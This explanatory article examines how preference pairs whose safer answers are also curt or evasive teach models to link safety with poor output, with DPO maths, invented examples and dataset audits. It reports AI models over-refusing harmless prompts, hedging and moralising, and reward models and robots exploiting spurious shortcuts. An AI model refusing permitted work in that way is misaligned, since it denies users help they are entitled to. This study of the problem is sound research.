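# Confounded Preference Pairs: How Models Learn to Link Safety with Poor Output, and How to Build Data That Does Not Teach It

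## What preference pairs are, and how safe answers come to be worse ones

To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of it. Further training then shapes how the model answers people, and much of that training uses preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. These pairs teach a model to be helpful, polite and safe, where "safe" means not helping anyone do harm. If the safer answer in a pair is usually also shorter, vaguer or clumsier, training can reward those traits along with safety, and the model may then give weak answers to harmless requests.

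Suppose a user wants help getting into a neighbor's wifi, an example from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022). One answer explains how in 200 words. The other is just "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." An annotator choosing the safer answer correctly picks the refusal, but the two answers differ in many ways besides safety, including length and detail.

| | Detailed answer | Refusal |
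|---|---|---|
| Safety | helps with a break-in | does not help |
| Length | about 200 words | 8 words |
| Detail | tools, settings, what to try if a step fails | none |
| Layout | numbered steps | one line |
| Tone | friendly and confident | apologetic |
| Opening | "Sure" | "I'm sorry" |
| Reasons | explains each step | gives none |
| Fit to the question | specific to wifi | would suit any request at all |
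| Writer | one language model | possibly a different one |

The label is a single bit applied to the whole text. Some differences between the two responses are unavoidable, since a safe answer has to leave out the break-in instructions. The rest are accidental, since a refusal could give its reasons and suggest asking the neighbor for a guest password. Safety is the intended attribute, the property the pair is meant to teach. Length, tone and the other accidental differences are nuisance attributes, which should not decide the preference.

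### From a pair to a trained model

Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score, the reward r, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

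Nobody can observe r directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it, usually a language model with its last layer changed to output a single number. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the chatbot from producing strange text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved since reinforcement learning began.

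Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the reinforcement learning problem above has an exact solution, and turned that solution around. The reward of an answer becomes β times the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the trained model, π, over its probability under the starting model, π_ref. A leftover term depends only on the prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that developers can compute straight from the pairs:

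loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Lowering the loss makes chosen answers more probable and rejected answers less probable than they were at the start of training. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its updates.

None of these formulas contains a term for safety. Their inputs are the two texts and which one won, and any regular difference between winners and losers can help explain the wins. The next section covers how much weight each difference gets.

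### Why the safer answer is so often the weaker one

Refusing a harmful request takes less skill than saying something useful about a sensitive subject. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its helpful-and-harmless data, one of the most widely used preference datasets. According to the paper, a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a prompt meant to provoke harm. To give that reply, a model only has to recognize that the request is harmful.

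The collection method added to the problem. On the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two answers. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* answer, and the conversation continued from there. The other answer became the preferred one by default, whether or not anyone thought it was good.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmlessness part of the dataset. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 43.7% were still harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless only because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it. The sorting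 is somewhat subjective. When the team labeled 400 conversations a second time, agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), though the totals hardly changed. The audit also covers only the chosen conversations, so it cannot show how much more often the model failed in them than in the rejected ones. Still, it is evidence of a link between safety and low quality in data that people have used to train more than 200 models.

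In the harmlessness part of the training set, chosen answers are shorter on average than rejected ones, at about 39 tokens compared with about 50 (a token is a word or a piece of one). These averages come from subtracting the helpfulness part from the audit's token counts for the whole set. In the helpfulness part, chosen answers are longer, averaging 84.7 tokens compared with 76.5 for rejected ones.

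That reversal matters more because annotators judged different prompts for each goal. Conversations in the helpfulness part are mostly about topics like cooking, history and holidays, while those in the harmlessness part are mostly about topics like piracy, alcohol and slurs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that in this dataset the annotator's goal coincides perfectly with the type of prompt. The data therefore contain no helpfulness judgments on provocative prompts and no harmlessness judgments on ordinary ones. Bai and colleagues saw an early symptom of this when reward models trained mainly for one goal did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about the second goal would score at chance, so a score below chance suggests that traits preferred in one part are rejected in the other. Reward models trained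 on a mixture of the two did better, especially large ones.

Correlation can also come from which model wrote each answer. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to take the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a weaker model or from the model in training. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, for instance, pairs chosen answers from GPT-4 with rejected ones from the much smaller LLaMA-13B. Every model has its own habits of phrasing, and a simple classifier can learn to use them to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. The chosen answer may well be the better written one here, so this shortcut ties safety to the style of the model that wrote it, but not always to poor output.

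The case against filters is more of a guess. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU), criticizes moderation tools that score single utterances for toxicity, because they throw out many prompts that a model could have answered safely. Running such a tool over candidate answers would presumably remove some frank, detailed and safe answers about drug doses, and keep every one-line refusal. Nobody seems to have measured this on preference pairs.

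BeaverTails annotators call an answer safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and every safe answer must outrank every harmful one on harmlessness. Gibberish can therefore count as safe and rank above a coherent but harmful answer. The answers came from a 7-billion-parameter model at a very random sampling setting. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), who built the successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, report that such settings could produce garbled text. They filtered for it and cut garbled or unclear answers by 32%. Chehbouni and colleagues estimate that 19% of outputs in BeaverTails' harmless conversations are unhelpful. The estimate is rough because it relies on a classifier they trained on the Anthropic data, which was right about 79% of the time on unhelpful answers.

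Finally, language models now do much of the labeling, and their instructions can favor a certain tone. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the automated judge for harmlessness is prompted to check whether a response gives sensitive advice "without modesty or care". A response could pass this check just by adding a sentence of hedging, though this concern is based on the prompt's wording, not a measured effect. *Constitutional AI* provides somewhat more direct evidence. A model supplied all the harmlessness labels, and chatbots trained too long on them became preachy or added stock comfort ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most replies to provocative prompts. Judging by samples, rewriting the labeling principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

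### Evasive answers, and attempts to get rid of them

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saw the consequences while still collecting data. They report that, at one stage, many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure at all. They concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. Because workers had always picked the worse answer, models could learn from the data what to avoid but, beyond the first turn of a conversation, never what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. The team wanted models to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining the problem with such a request and trying to talk the person out of it. As a stopgap, they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

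This training made the models worse at conversation, but on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the team's 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did as well as before or better. Only the small models did worse. Anyone who checked for a learned trade-off using only benchmark scores could have missed it.

Chehbouni and colleagues later reproduced the evasiveness under simpler conditions. They trained three small, older models with DPO, once on the helpfulness part alone and once on the full dataset, and tested them on XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts and harmless ones that merely look dangerous. With the full data, GPT-2 Large went from refusing almost no dangerous prompts to refusing 61%, and from refusing 0.1% of the harmless prompts to refusing 34%. The share of its outputs containing "sorry" rose from 0.1% to 20%. Another of the models, asked how to terminate a contract, replied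 that it didn't understand the question, a kind of failure that was often preferred in the harmlessness data.

The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, though, because the full dataset adds new topics as well as poor winning answers. When the team removed every prompt that named a demographic group, refusals of harmless prompts fell in two of the three models, so some of the effect probably comes from topic words.

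*Constitutional AI* appeared eight months after the first Anthropic paper and made non-evasiveness an explicit goal. Bai and colleagues attributed the earlier evasiveness to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded it. In the new method, a model criticizes and rewrites its own harmful answers. Its revised reply to the wifi question calls the hack an invasion of privacy, advises against it and mentions the legal risk. The team also told the people comparing finished models that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that gave an explanation. In these comparisons, the older helpful-and-harmless model lost much of its measured lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to help. The team attributes this to the new instruction, although they had also switched to a different pool of workers. They describe the new models as "virtually never evasive".

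The Peking University group changed the labels instead. Its BeaverTails dataset was the first to rank the same answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about how to become a serial killer. The fuller, better organized answer ranks higher on helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher on harmlessness. They use the two rankings to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximize the reward while holding the expected cost below a limit. Annotators also agreed more often when the labels were separate, 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness, against 61.65% when one label had to cover both. Later work such as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on this separation.

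PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as a single overall label. Judges preferred one fine-tuned model to its original on harmlessness 94.0% of the time after training with the separate labels, and 88.6% of the time after training with the single label. On helpfulness, the figures were 87.4% and 84.3%. The algorithm may account for part of the difference, since Ji and colleagues used Safe RLHF with the separate labels and ordinary reinforcement learning with the single one.

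Separate labels for safety and helpfulness can record that a curt refusal is safe *and* unhelpful, which a single label can't. But they don't change the answers themselves, so if the safest answers in the harmlessness ranking are mostly short and apologetic, the cost model can still learn that short and apologetic means safe. It is an open question whether the PKU data has this pattern. The reported average length of a BeaverTails answer is 61.38 words, but separate averages for safe and unsafe answers don't seem to have been published. Anyone could compute them, since the safety labels are public.

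### What "confounded" means

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who write specialized questions and also prefer technical answers. Their expertise affects both the texts they see and which answers they prefer, but the data doesn't record it. By that standard, the shortness of a refusal is a trait of the answer that happens to go along with another trait, rather than a confounder.

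The looser sense of "confounded" is more useful here. Pairs are confounded in this sense when any nuisance attribute regularly accompanies safety, whatever the reason. The strict sense would require knowledge that the data can't supply. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that preference data alone cannot fully settle which features of an answer matter to its quality and which only correlate with it.

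A learned trade-off is a loss of quality that a model picks up from confounded pairs and that safety does not require, such as being unable to explain how to end a contract. Safety does require some losses, since a harmless answer cannot give a would-be killer the instructions he asked for. But Chehbouni and colleagues found that half of 100 influential papers citing the Anthropic dataset mention a trade-off or "alignment tax" as a consequence of safety itself, rather than of crude objectives or poor data.

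## How training turns a correlation into a learned trade-off

For a simple enough model, a short calculation gives the weight that training puts on each consistent difference between winning and losing answers. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) did this calculation for DPO in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* and concluded that an attribute that merely accompanies quality will almost always influence the model, even with unlimited data. This is somewhat too strong, because the weight on everything other than safety can go to zero if the model can judge safety perfectly and annotators respond to nothing else. Real safety data probably rarely meets those conditions.

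### DPO as a regression on differences

The calculation describes each answer by a list of numbers, or features, written φ. One number might measure how safe the answer is and another how short it is. Moya and colleagues split the features into causal ones (the intended attributes), which determine how good the answer is, and spurious ones (the nuisance attributes), which only correlate with how good it is.

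The model has a list of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature. Its probability of giving an answer is proportional to exp(θ·φ), where θ·φ is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. This is a log-linear model. In a real language model, training can change the features as well as their weights. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same work, call the log-linear picture "wrong-but-useful". They argue that a short round of fine-tuning may mostly reweight features the model already has.

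For a log-linear model that started with weights θ_ref, the DPO reward of an answer comes to β(θ − θ_ref)·φ, apart from terms that cancel within a pair. Write w for β(θ − θ_ref), the scaled change in the weights, and Δ for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The loss on a pair is then

loss = −log σ(w·Δ)

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. Here, the measurements are the differences between the two answers, and the outcome is which answer won. A reward model with a linear score has the same loss, so the rest of the argument applies to it too.

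When training starts, the weights w are all zero, so every pair has the same influence. The first step therefore moves each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference between winners and losers on that feature. If winners are shorter on average, this step increases the weight on shortness.

Logistic regression has no general formula for the final weights, so Moya and colleagues replace the curve σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4. The line is accurate to within 0.02 as long as the score gap z stays between −1 and 1. With only two features, safety and shortness, the solution is short enough to write out:

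w_short = 2 (A·m_short − C·m_safe) / (A·B − C²)

Here m_safe and m_short are the average differences in safety and shortness between winner and loser. A is the average squared difference in safety, B is the average squared difference in shortness, and C is the average product of the two differences.

The numerator contains both channels that Moya and colleagues identify. They call A·m_short the mean bias, where shortness gains weight because winners are shorter on average. They call the other term correlation leakage and describe it as weight that belongs to the causal features but leaks into the spurious ones.

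When short answers tend to be safe and safe answers tend to win, C and m_safe are both positive, so the leakage term *lowers* the weight on shortness. Like a control variable in a regression, it subtracts the part of short answers' success that safety already explains. Shortness keeps a positive weight only if it predicts winning better than its link with safety would suggest. If winners were no shorter than losers on average but C were still positive, leakage alone would make the model mildly averse to short answers.

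### An invented example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and the safer answer wins every time. The model has an internal signal of which answer is safer, and that signal is right in 90% of the pairs. The shorter answer wins in 80% of the pairs, and this rate is the same whether the signal is right or wrong.

| Safety signal | Winner is | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| right | shorter | 720 |
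| right | longer | 180 |
| wrong | shorter | 80 |
| wrong | longer | 20 |

Each difference is scored +1 if it favors the winner and −1 if it favors the loser. The exact logistic weights are then the log odds: ln(900/100) = 2.20 for the safety signal and ln(800/200) = 1.39 for shortness. When the model rates two answers as equally safe, it predicts that the shorter one wins with probability σ(1.39) = 0.8.

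No annotator in this example cared about length. The model gave weight to shortness because of the 100 pairs in which the safety signal was wrong. The shorter answer won in 80 of those, so using length improves the model's predictions.

Accuracy would not reveal the change. Because 2.20 is larger than 1.39, the model always follows its safety signal when it conflicts with length, so it ranks 900 pairs correctly whether or not it uses length. Using length does improve its confidence. The average loss, which training minimizes, falls from 0.325 with the safety signal alone to 0.252 with both.

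The model's own writing could also change more than the figure of 0.8 suggests. In DPO, the reward gap is β times a change in log-odds. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a gap of 1.39 requires the odds of writing the short answer instead of the long one to rise by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. Training normally stops far short of that, but reducing the loss still moves the odds in that direction.

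The straight-line formula gives smaller weights here, 1.33 and 0.56, because score gaps in the example reach 3.6, where the line no longer fits the curve. In this calculation, A and B are 1, the average differences are 0.8 and 0.6, and C is 0.48. C is positive even though the two attributes are independent, because both favor the winner. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the uncorrected formula also underestimated the spurious weights when gaps were not small, and correcting for the curve made the formula match the simulations again.

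If the shorter response won in half of the pairs, the weight on shortness would be ln(500/500) = 0, which is the reason to balance a dataset by length.

### When the weight is zero

The theorem in Moya and colleagues applies whenever the average spurious difference or the cross term C is nonzero. The spurious weight is then "generically" nonzero, meaning that the exceptions form a set of measure zero. Averages drawn at random would have zero probability of making the two terms in the numerator cancel exactly. But these averages come from people's choices, and one ordinary pattern of choices makes the two terms cancel.

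In a variant of the example, the model's safety signal is always right and the annotators are fallible instead. They pick the safer answer 85% of the time, whatever its length, and the safer answer is still the shorter one in 80% of pairs. The average safety difference is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The winner is shorter in 71% of pairs (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2), so the average difference in shortness is 0.42. C is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The numerator is 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.70, which is exactly zero. Full logistic regression gives the same result, with a weight of 1.73 on safety and zero on length, even though the winner is usually the shorter answer.

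The numbers follow from a textbook property of logistic regression. The paper assumes that changing only the spurious features doesn't change human preferences. If the model's features also capture what annotators respond to, and annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, then with enough data logistic regression recovers the annotators' weights, including the zero weights on spurious features. A very natural reading of the paper's assumptions therefore falls among the exceptions to its theorem.

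A nuisance attribute therefore keeps its weight at the end of training only under some further condition. The model's safety signal may be imperfect, as it was in the 1,000 pairs, or the attribute may predict the label beyond what safety predicts, for instance because annotators like brevity for its own sake. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post worried about an extreme version, in which labelers choose whatever looks good at low effort. If looks correlate with real quality at about 0.8, the commenter expected a model trained on such labels to put nearly all its weight on looks, which would be a correct fit to flawed labels.

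Ending training early can also leave a weight on shortness. In the example with fallible annotators, the first step raises this weight 60% as fast as the weight on safety (0.42 against 0.70). Under the straight-line approximation, and with small steps, the weight on shortness rises to about 0.33 by the time the weight on safety is 0.85, then falls back to zero. Fine-tuning often makes just one or a few passes through the data, so it could easily end before the weight on shortness returns to zero.

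Thornley and colleagues make the strongest claim, that spurious features gain weight even when every label is correct. This can be true while score gaps are small. Suppose the safer answer always wins and the model measures safety perfectly, but half of the pairs differ in safety by 0.5 and the other half by 2. If the winner is also shorter in 80% of pairs, independently of the safety gap, the numerator for length is 2.125 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 1.25, or about 0.34. The label shows which answer is safer but not by how much, so a score proportional to safety fits it badly, and adding length improves the fit. With very long training, length would matter less and less relative to safety, because safety alone can rank every pair correctly.

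The paper's simulations don't show how common the exceptions are, because several of them build the spurious weight into the data. In one, Moya and colleagues use no annotator and draw the feature differences from a normal distribution with a nonzero average and arbitrary correlations, so the averages don't depend on anyone's choices. In another, the simulated annotator also responds to the "spurious" features, which contradicts the paper's assumption. A model that gives those features weight has therefore learned the annotator's preferences correctly.

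In a third simulation, the annotator responds only to the causal features, but the spurious features correlate with them. The spurious weights rose too far and then drifted down during 15,000 training steps, ending somewhat above the formula's prediction. This is roughly what we would expect if the correct spurious weights were zero and training had not yet reached them.

One result is harder to explain: accuracy fell to just below chance when the model was tested after the correlation reversed. According to the listed settings, the labels in this experiment also depend only on causal features, so a full fit to them should have given the spurious features no weight. The experiment caps the overall size of the weights, which can push some weight onto correlated features, but the paper does not say whether this caused the drop.

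The appendix also has a small reward-learning simulation in which the spurious feature changes only when one particular causal feature changes by the same amount. Any split of the weight between the two then fits the data equally well. Such a dataset lacks overlap, meaning that some relevant combinations of attributes never occur in it. The equivalent in safety training would be a dataset in which every safe answer is terse and every harmful one is detailed. The data would not show whether people objected to the harm or to the detail.

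### Why more of the same data does not help

With 1,000 pairs, the weight on shortness in the first example has a standard error of about 0.13. Collecting 100,000 pairs from the same source would cut this to 0.013, but the estimate would still center on 1.39 because the pattern is in the data.

Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this. They divide the model's shortfall when people use it into two parts. One comes from the limited sample and shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of pairs. The other comes from the difference between the training data and the situations in which people use the model, and sample size has no effect on it.

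Their experiment with a small neural network shows the same plateau. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, and increasing the number of training pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 hardly changed this. The experiment meets the condition of an imperfect signal because each of the ten causal features had as much noise as there was variation in quality, while one shortcut feature tracked quality with much less noise.

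*Different* data can help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers control the hidden factors behind preferences rather than gather preferences passively, and that they collect new data where the model is still unsure. For safety pairs, developers could collect detailed safe answers and pair them with terse harmful ones. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, pairs of equally good answers with the winner assigned at random.

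### When the weight does harm

A weight on shortness is harmless, and even slightly useful, as long as safe answers are shorter about as often in use as they were in training. Moya and colleagues show that, when score gaps are small and the causal features behave as they did in training, the damage depends on the spurious weight multiplied by the change in the average spurious difference. If either is zero, this source of harm disappears. The direction of the change also matters, because if safe answers were shorter even more often in use than in training, the weight would help the model more than before.

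Two answers to a harmless question, such as how to end a contract, are normally both safe, so the safety weight doesn't affect the comparison. In the invented example, the shorter answer scores 1.39 higher, so if the longer answer is better 80% of the time, the model prefers the worse answer 80% of the time. In this simplest form of a learned trade-off, pairs about break-ins made the model worse at explaining contracts. A real model would also have learned from helpfulness data that detail is often good, so the effect would be weaker.

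The paper's appendix gives safety examples, though no experiment tests them. If safe answers in the training data tend to hedge, but hedging is equally common among safe and unsafe answers in deployment, the model will underrate safe answers that are direct. If harmful answers in deployment hedge even more than safe ones, the model may rate the harmful ones as safe, and the nuisance attribute then reduces safety as well as quality.

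### Evidence from trained models

The experiments on this mechanism cover robots, hotels and general language tasks. None uses pairs in which the safer answer is also the worse one, so they apply to learned trade-offs in safety training only by analogy.

Researchers found the problem in robotics before they studied it closely in chatbots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching a person's itch. Each reward model learned from 52,326 preferences generated from a known true reward. The team then trained one robot to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true one.

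| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so the problem was the rewards, not the robots' training. In the reaching task, high speed happened to correlate with slightly better performance in the data, and the arm learned to fold up and spin. In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that moving further in that direction was always better, which encouraged the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

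In a separate comparison on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, leaving the position of the spoon as its main, imperfect signal. The robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The reward model gave more weight to a joint angle and to parts of the arm's motion that had no bearing on the true reward. A robot that could not see the food but trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time.

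Noise in the preferences did similar damage, and accuracy on held-out pairs did not reliably reveal it. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behavior than others with 98.5%. Reward models for language also rely on shortcuts, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and flattery among them.

Moya and colleagues ran the closest test of ordinary DPO on a language model, using the small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each prompt described two hotels and asked which was better for the user. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance from the destination, star rating and amenities. The descriptions also included seven irrelevant facts, such as building age, lobby size and number of employees. In the 5,000 training pairs, better hotels had newer buildings, bigger lobbies and more staff, with a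 correlation of 0.99. The preferred answer was always the hotel with the higher true value.

After DPO training, the model chose correctly in 92% of test pairs that had the same correlation. When the researchers removed the correlation, accuracy fell to 74%, and when they reversed it, to 64%. The last figure was stable across five training runs, averaging 64.1% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Random guessing would score 50%, and a model that relied only on the irrelevant facts would get almost every reversed pair wrong. This model evidently used both relevant and irrelevant information.

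The drop may well have happened because true value was hard for the model to work out. Biased annotators can't explain it, since the labels were never wrong. One sample prompt compares a $98 hotel with 2.5 stars, 4.6 miles from a convention center, with a $300 hotel with four stars, 1.9 miles away. Weighing those facts takes some calculation, whereas the model could get the answer from the size of the lobby almost every time. Safety may be similar. A model needs to know something about drugs to tell whether a detailed answer about doses is safe, but it can spot "I'm sorry" without that knowledge.

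The experiment has no control model trained on descriptions without the irrelevant facts, so some of the errors in the 74% test may come from the difficulty of the task rather than a learned habit. A correlation of 0.99 is also extreme. The average length gap in Anthropic's harmlessness data is about 11 tokens, so many pairs could be exceptions to the pattern.

Results are less uniform across other tasks and training methods. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh et al., 2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The tasks were synthetic, and the level of spurious correlation in the training data was either 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher level. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematical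 reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depend heavily on context.

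## Deciding what to hold equal between the two answers

The refusal in the wifi example differs from the detailed answer in nine ways. Equalizing all nine would make the answers identical, so a developer building pairs first has to decide which differences to keep. The refusal has to omit the break-in instructions to be safe, but it doesn't have to be curt. Some of the lost length is a side effect of omitting the instructions.

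To sort a difference, a developer can ask whether a skilled writer could remove it without making the answer less safe. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives a more formal version of this test for text classifiers, using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a given feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would give it the first example's label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" is often necessary for one sentence to contradict another, but it is rarely sufficient.

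By this standard, an answer about break-ins almost always needs working instructions to be harmful. Instructions are far from sufficient for harm in general, since step-by-step advice on ending a contract harms nobody. An apology is neither necessary nor sufficient for an answer to be harmful.

The distinction affects what balancing can achieve. Joshi and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data balanced so that a chosen feature no longer predicted the answer. When the feature was a pair of exclamation marks, models trained on sentences with the marks did about as well on sentences without them. When it was the share of words the two sentences had in common, performance differed widely between groups of examples. Erasing shared words from the model's internal representation also cut its accuracy sharply, while erasing the exclamation marks had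 little effect. These were classification tasks, not preference pairs, but a reward model that could no longer detect detail would presumably have similar trouble recognizing harm.

### Refusal, specificity, length, hedging and tone

Safety requires refusal only for some prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. If the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives high-level guidance without working details. If it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, briefly says why and suggests an alternative. Under this policy, a refusal is required in the last case but a mistake in the first. Even a required refusal can be useful, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes refusals more explanatory and constructive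 without changing what the model refuses.

Specificity has to be split into operational detail and other detail. The test in OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so the amount of operational detail is part of the definition of safety. The policy allows a broad overview of commonly known car-theft methods, for example, but not targeted help. Other detail is harmless. When a user asked for the currents, battery type and wire lengths needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge, GPT-5 withheld the numbers but named the relevant safety standards, listed what to look for in the manufacturer's data sheet and offered a circuit model with symbols in place of values.

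An answer's length depends partly on how specific it is. Leaving out the dangerous steps makes an answer shorter, though it can use some of the space to give reasons and alternatives. An eight-word refusal leaves out much more than it needs to for safety.

Hedging also has two forms. A warning that a safe drug dose depends on body weight is accurate, and removing it would make the answer worse. A general disclaimer that would suit any answer is incidental to the answer. Refusals don't need hedges. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, checked 77 refusals by hand for phrases that soften the refusal itself and found none.

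Tone is the clearest example of a feature that is incidental to refusing. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 recent models and separately recorded whether each model declined, what reason it gave, and whether the response included features such as apology, empathy, disapproval of the request and offers of other help. Most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, and many of the refusals were strongly moralizing, but models differed in how they refused, so a model can decline without taking any particular tone. The categories are also clear enough for people to apply. Two coders agreed perfectly on whether a model had declined and why, and almost perfectly on the accompanying features (an average kappa of 0.953).

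In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine a harmless or malicious motive for a question and then rate a prewritten response. Every kind of refusal lowered ratings compared with a full answer, but giving general information without usable details lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Five reward models and a GPT-4o judge often scored these general responses lowest, and several of them ranked flat refusals first when the motive was malicious.

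This is fairly direct evidence that some reward models score curt safe answers above ones that users like better. It doesn't show that confounded pairs caused the preference. The general answers were deliberately vague and included no notice that information had been withheld, which might reasonably lower their scores. A developer could keep the general information and add a plain statement of what is missing.

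### Real and learned trade-offs

Someone who wants to break into a network will get less from any safe answer, however well written, and that is a real trade-off. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues preferred full answers even when playing a malicious user. User satisfaction on harmful prompts should therefore fall when a model becomes safer, and this drop doesn't mean the data is faulty.

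A learned trade-off should disappear when developers change the training and keep the safety. Yuan and colleagues came close to testing for one. They trained two versions of a model with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. The first learned when to refuse. The second learned from a reward that multiplied two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

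A fully harmful answer gets zero reward, no matter how helpful it is. A curt refusal with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1, while an equally safe answer that offers good alternatives might get 0.6. The helpfulness score counts support for the user's underlying goals as well as direct compliance, so the model can get a high reward without revealing the dangerous details.

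Outside reviewers compared the two versions on prompts about illicit behavior. They judged 90% of the second version's answers safe, against 87% of the first's. They found the second more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. Much of the loss in helpfulness from refusal training was evidently unnecessary for safety.

Automated grading produced similar results. Helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale among safe answers to malicious prompts, though the scale by definition gives every bare refusal the lowest score. On harmless prompts, where a learned trade-off would do the most damage, the gain was small but statistically significant. Safety fell slightly on one group of prompts, malicious requests about illicit behavior.

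The comparison doesn't show that confounded pairs were the cause. The new training rewarded helpfulness directly, which may have improved answers even if the old training had taught no bad association. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat lost quality as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, takes a similar position on the "alignment tax" and recommends measuring safety, fit to preferences and usefulness together.

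### Answers as treatments

"What would happen if the refusal were as long as the other answer?" is a causal question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar answer such questions with a framework that statisticians use for drug trials. The treatment is a prompt x together with two answers, y and y′, and the outcome is the annotator's label. Each annotator has a *potential outcome* for every possible pair, written L(x; y, y′), the label they would give if they saw that pair. Researchers observe it only for pairs the annotator actually saw, just as a doctor cannot observe how a treated patient would have done without the drug.

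Three assumptions allow recorded labels to stand in for the missing ones:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the annotator's potential outcome for the pair they saw, or L = L(X; Y, Y′). Capital letters stand for the texts that they happened to see.
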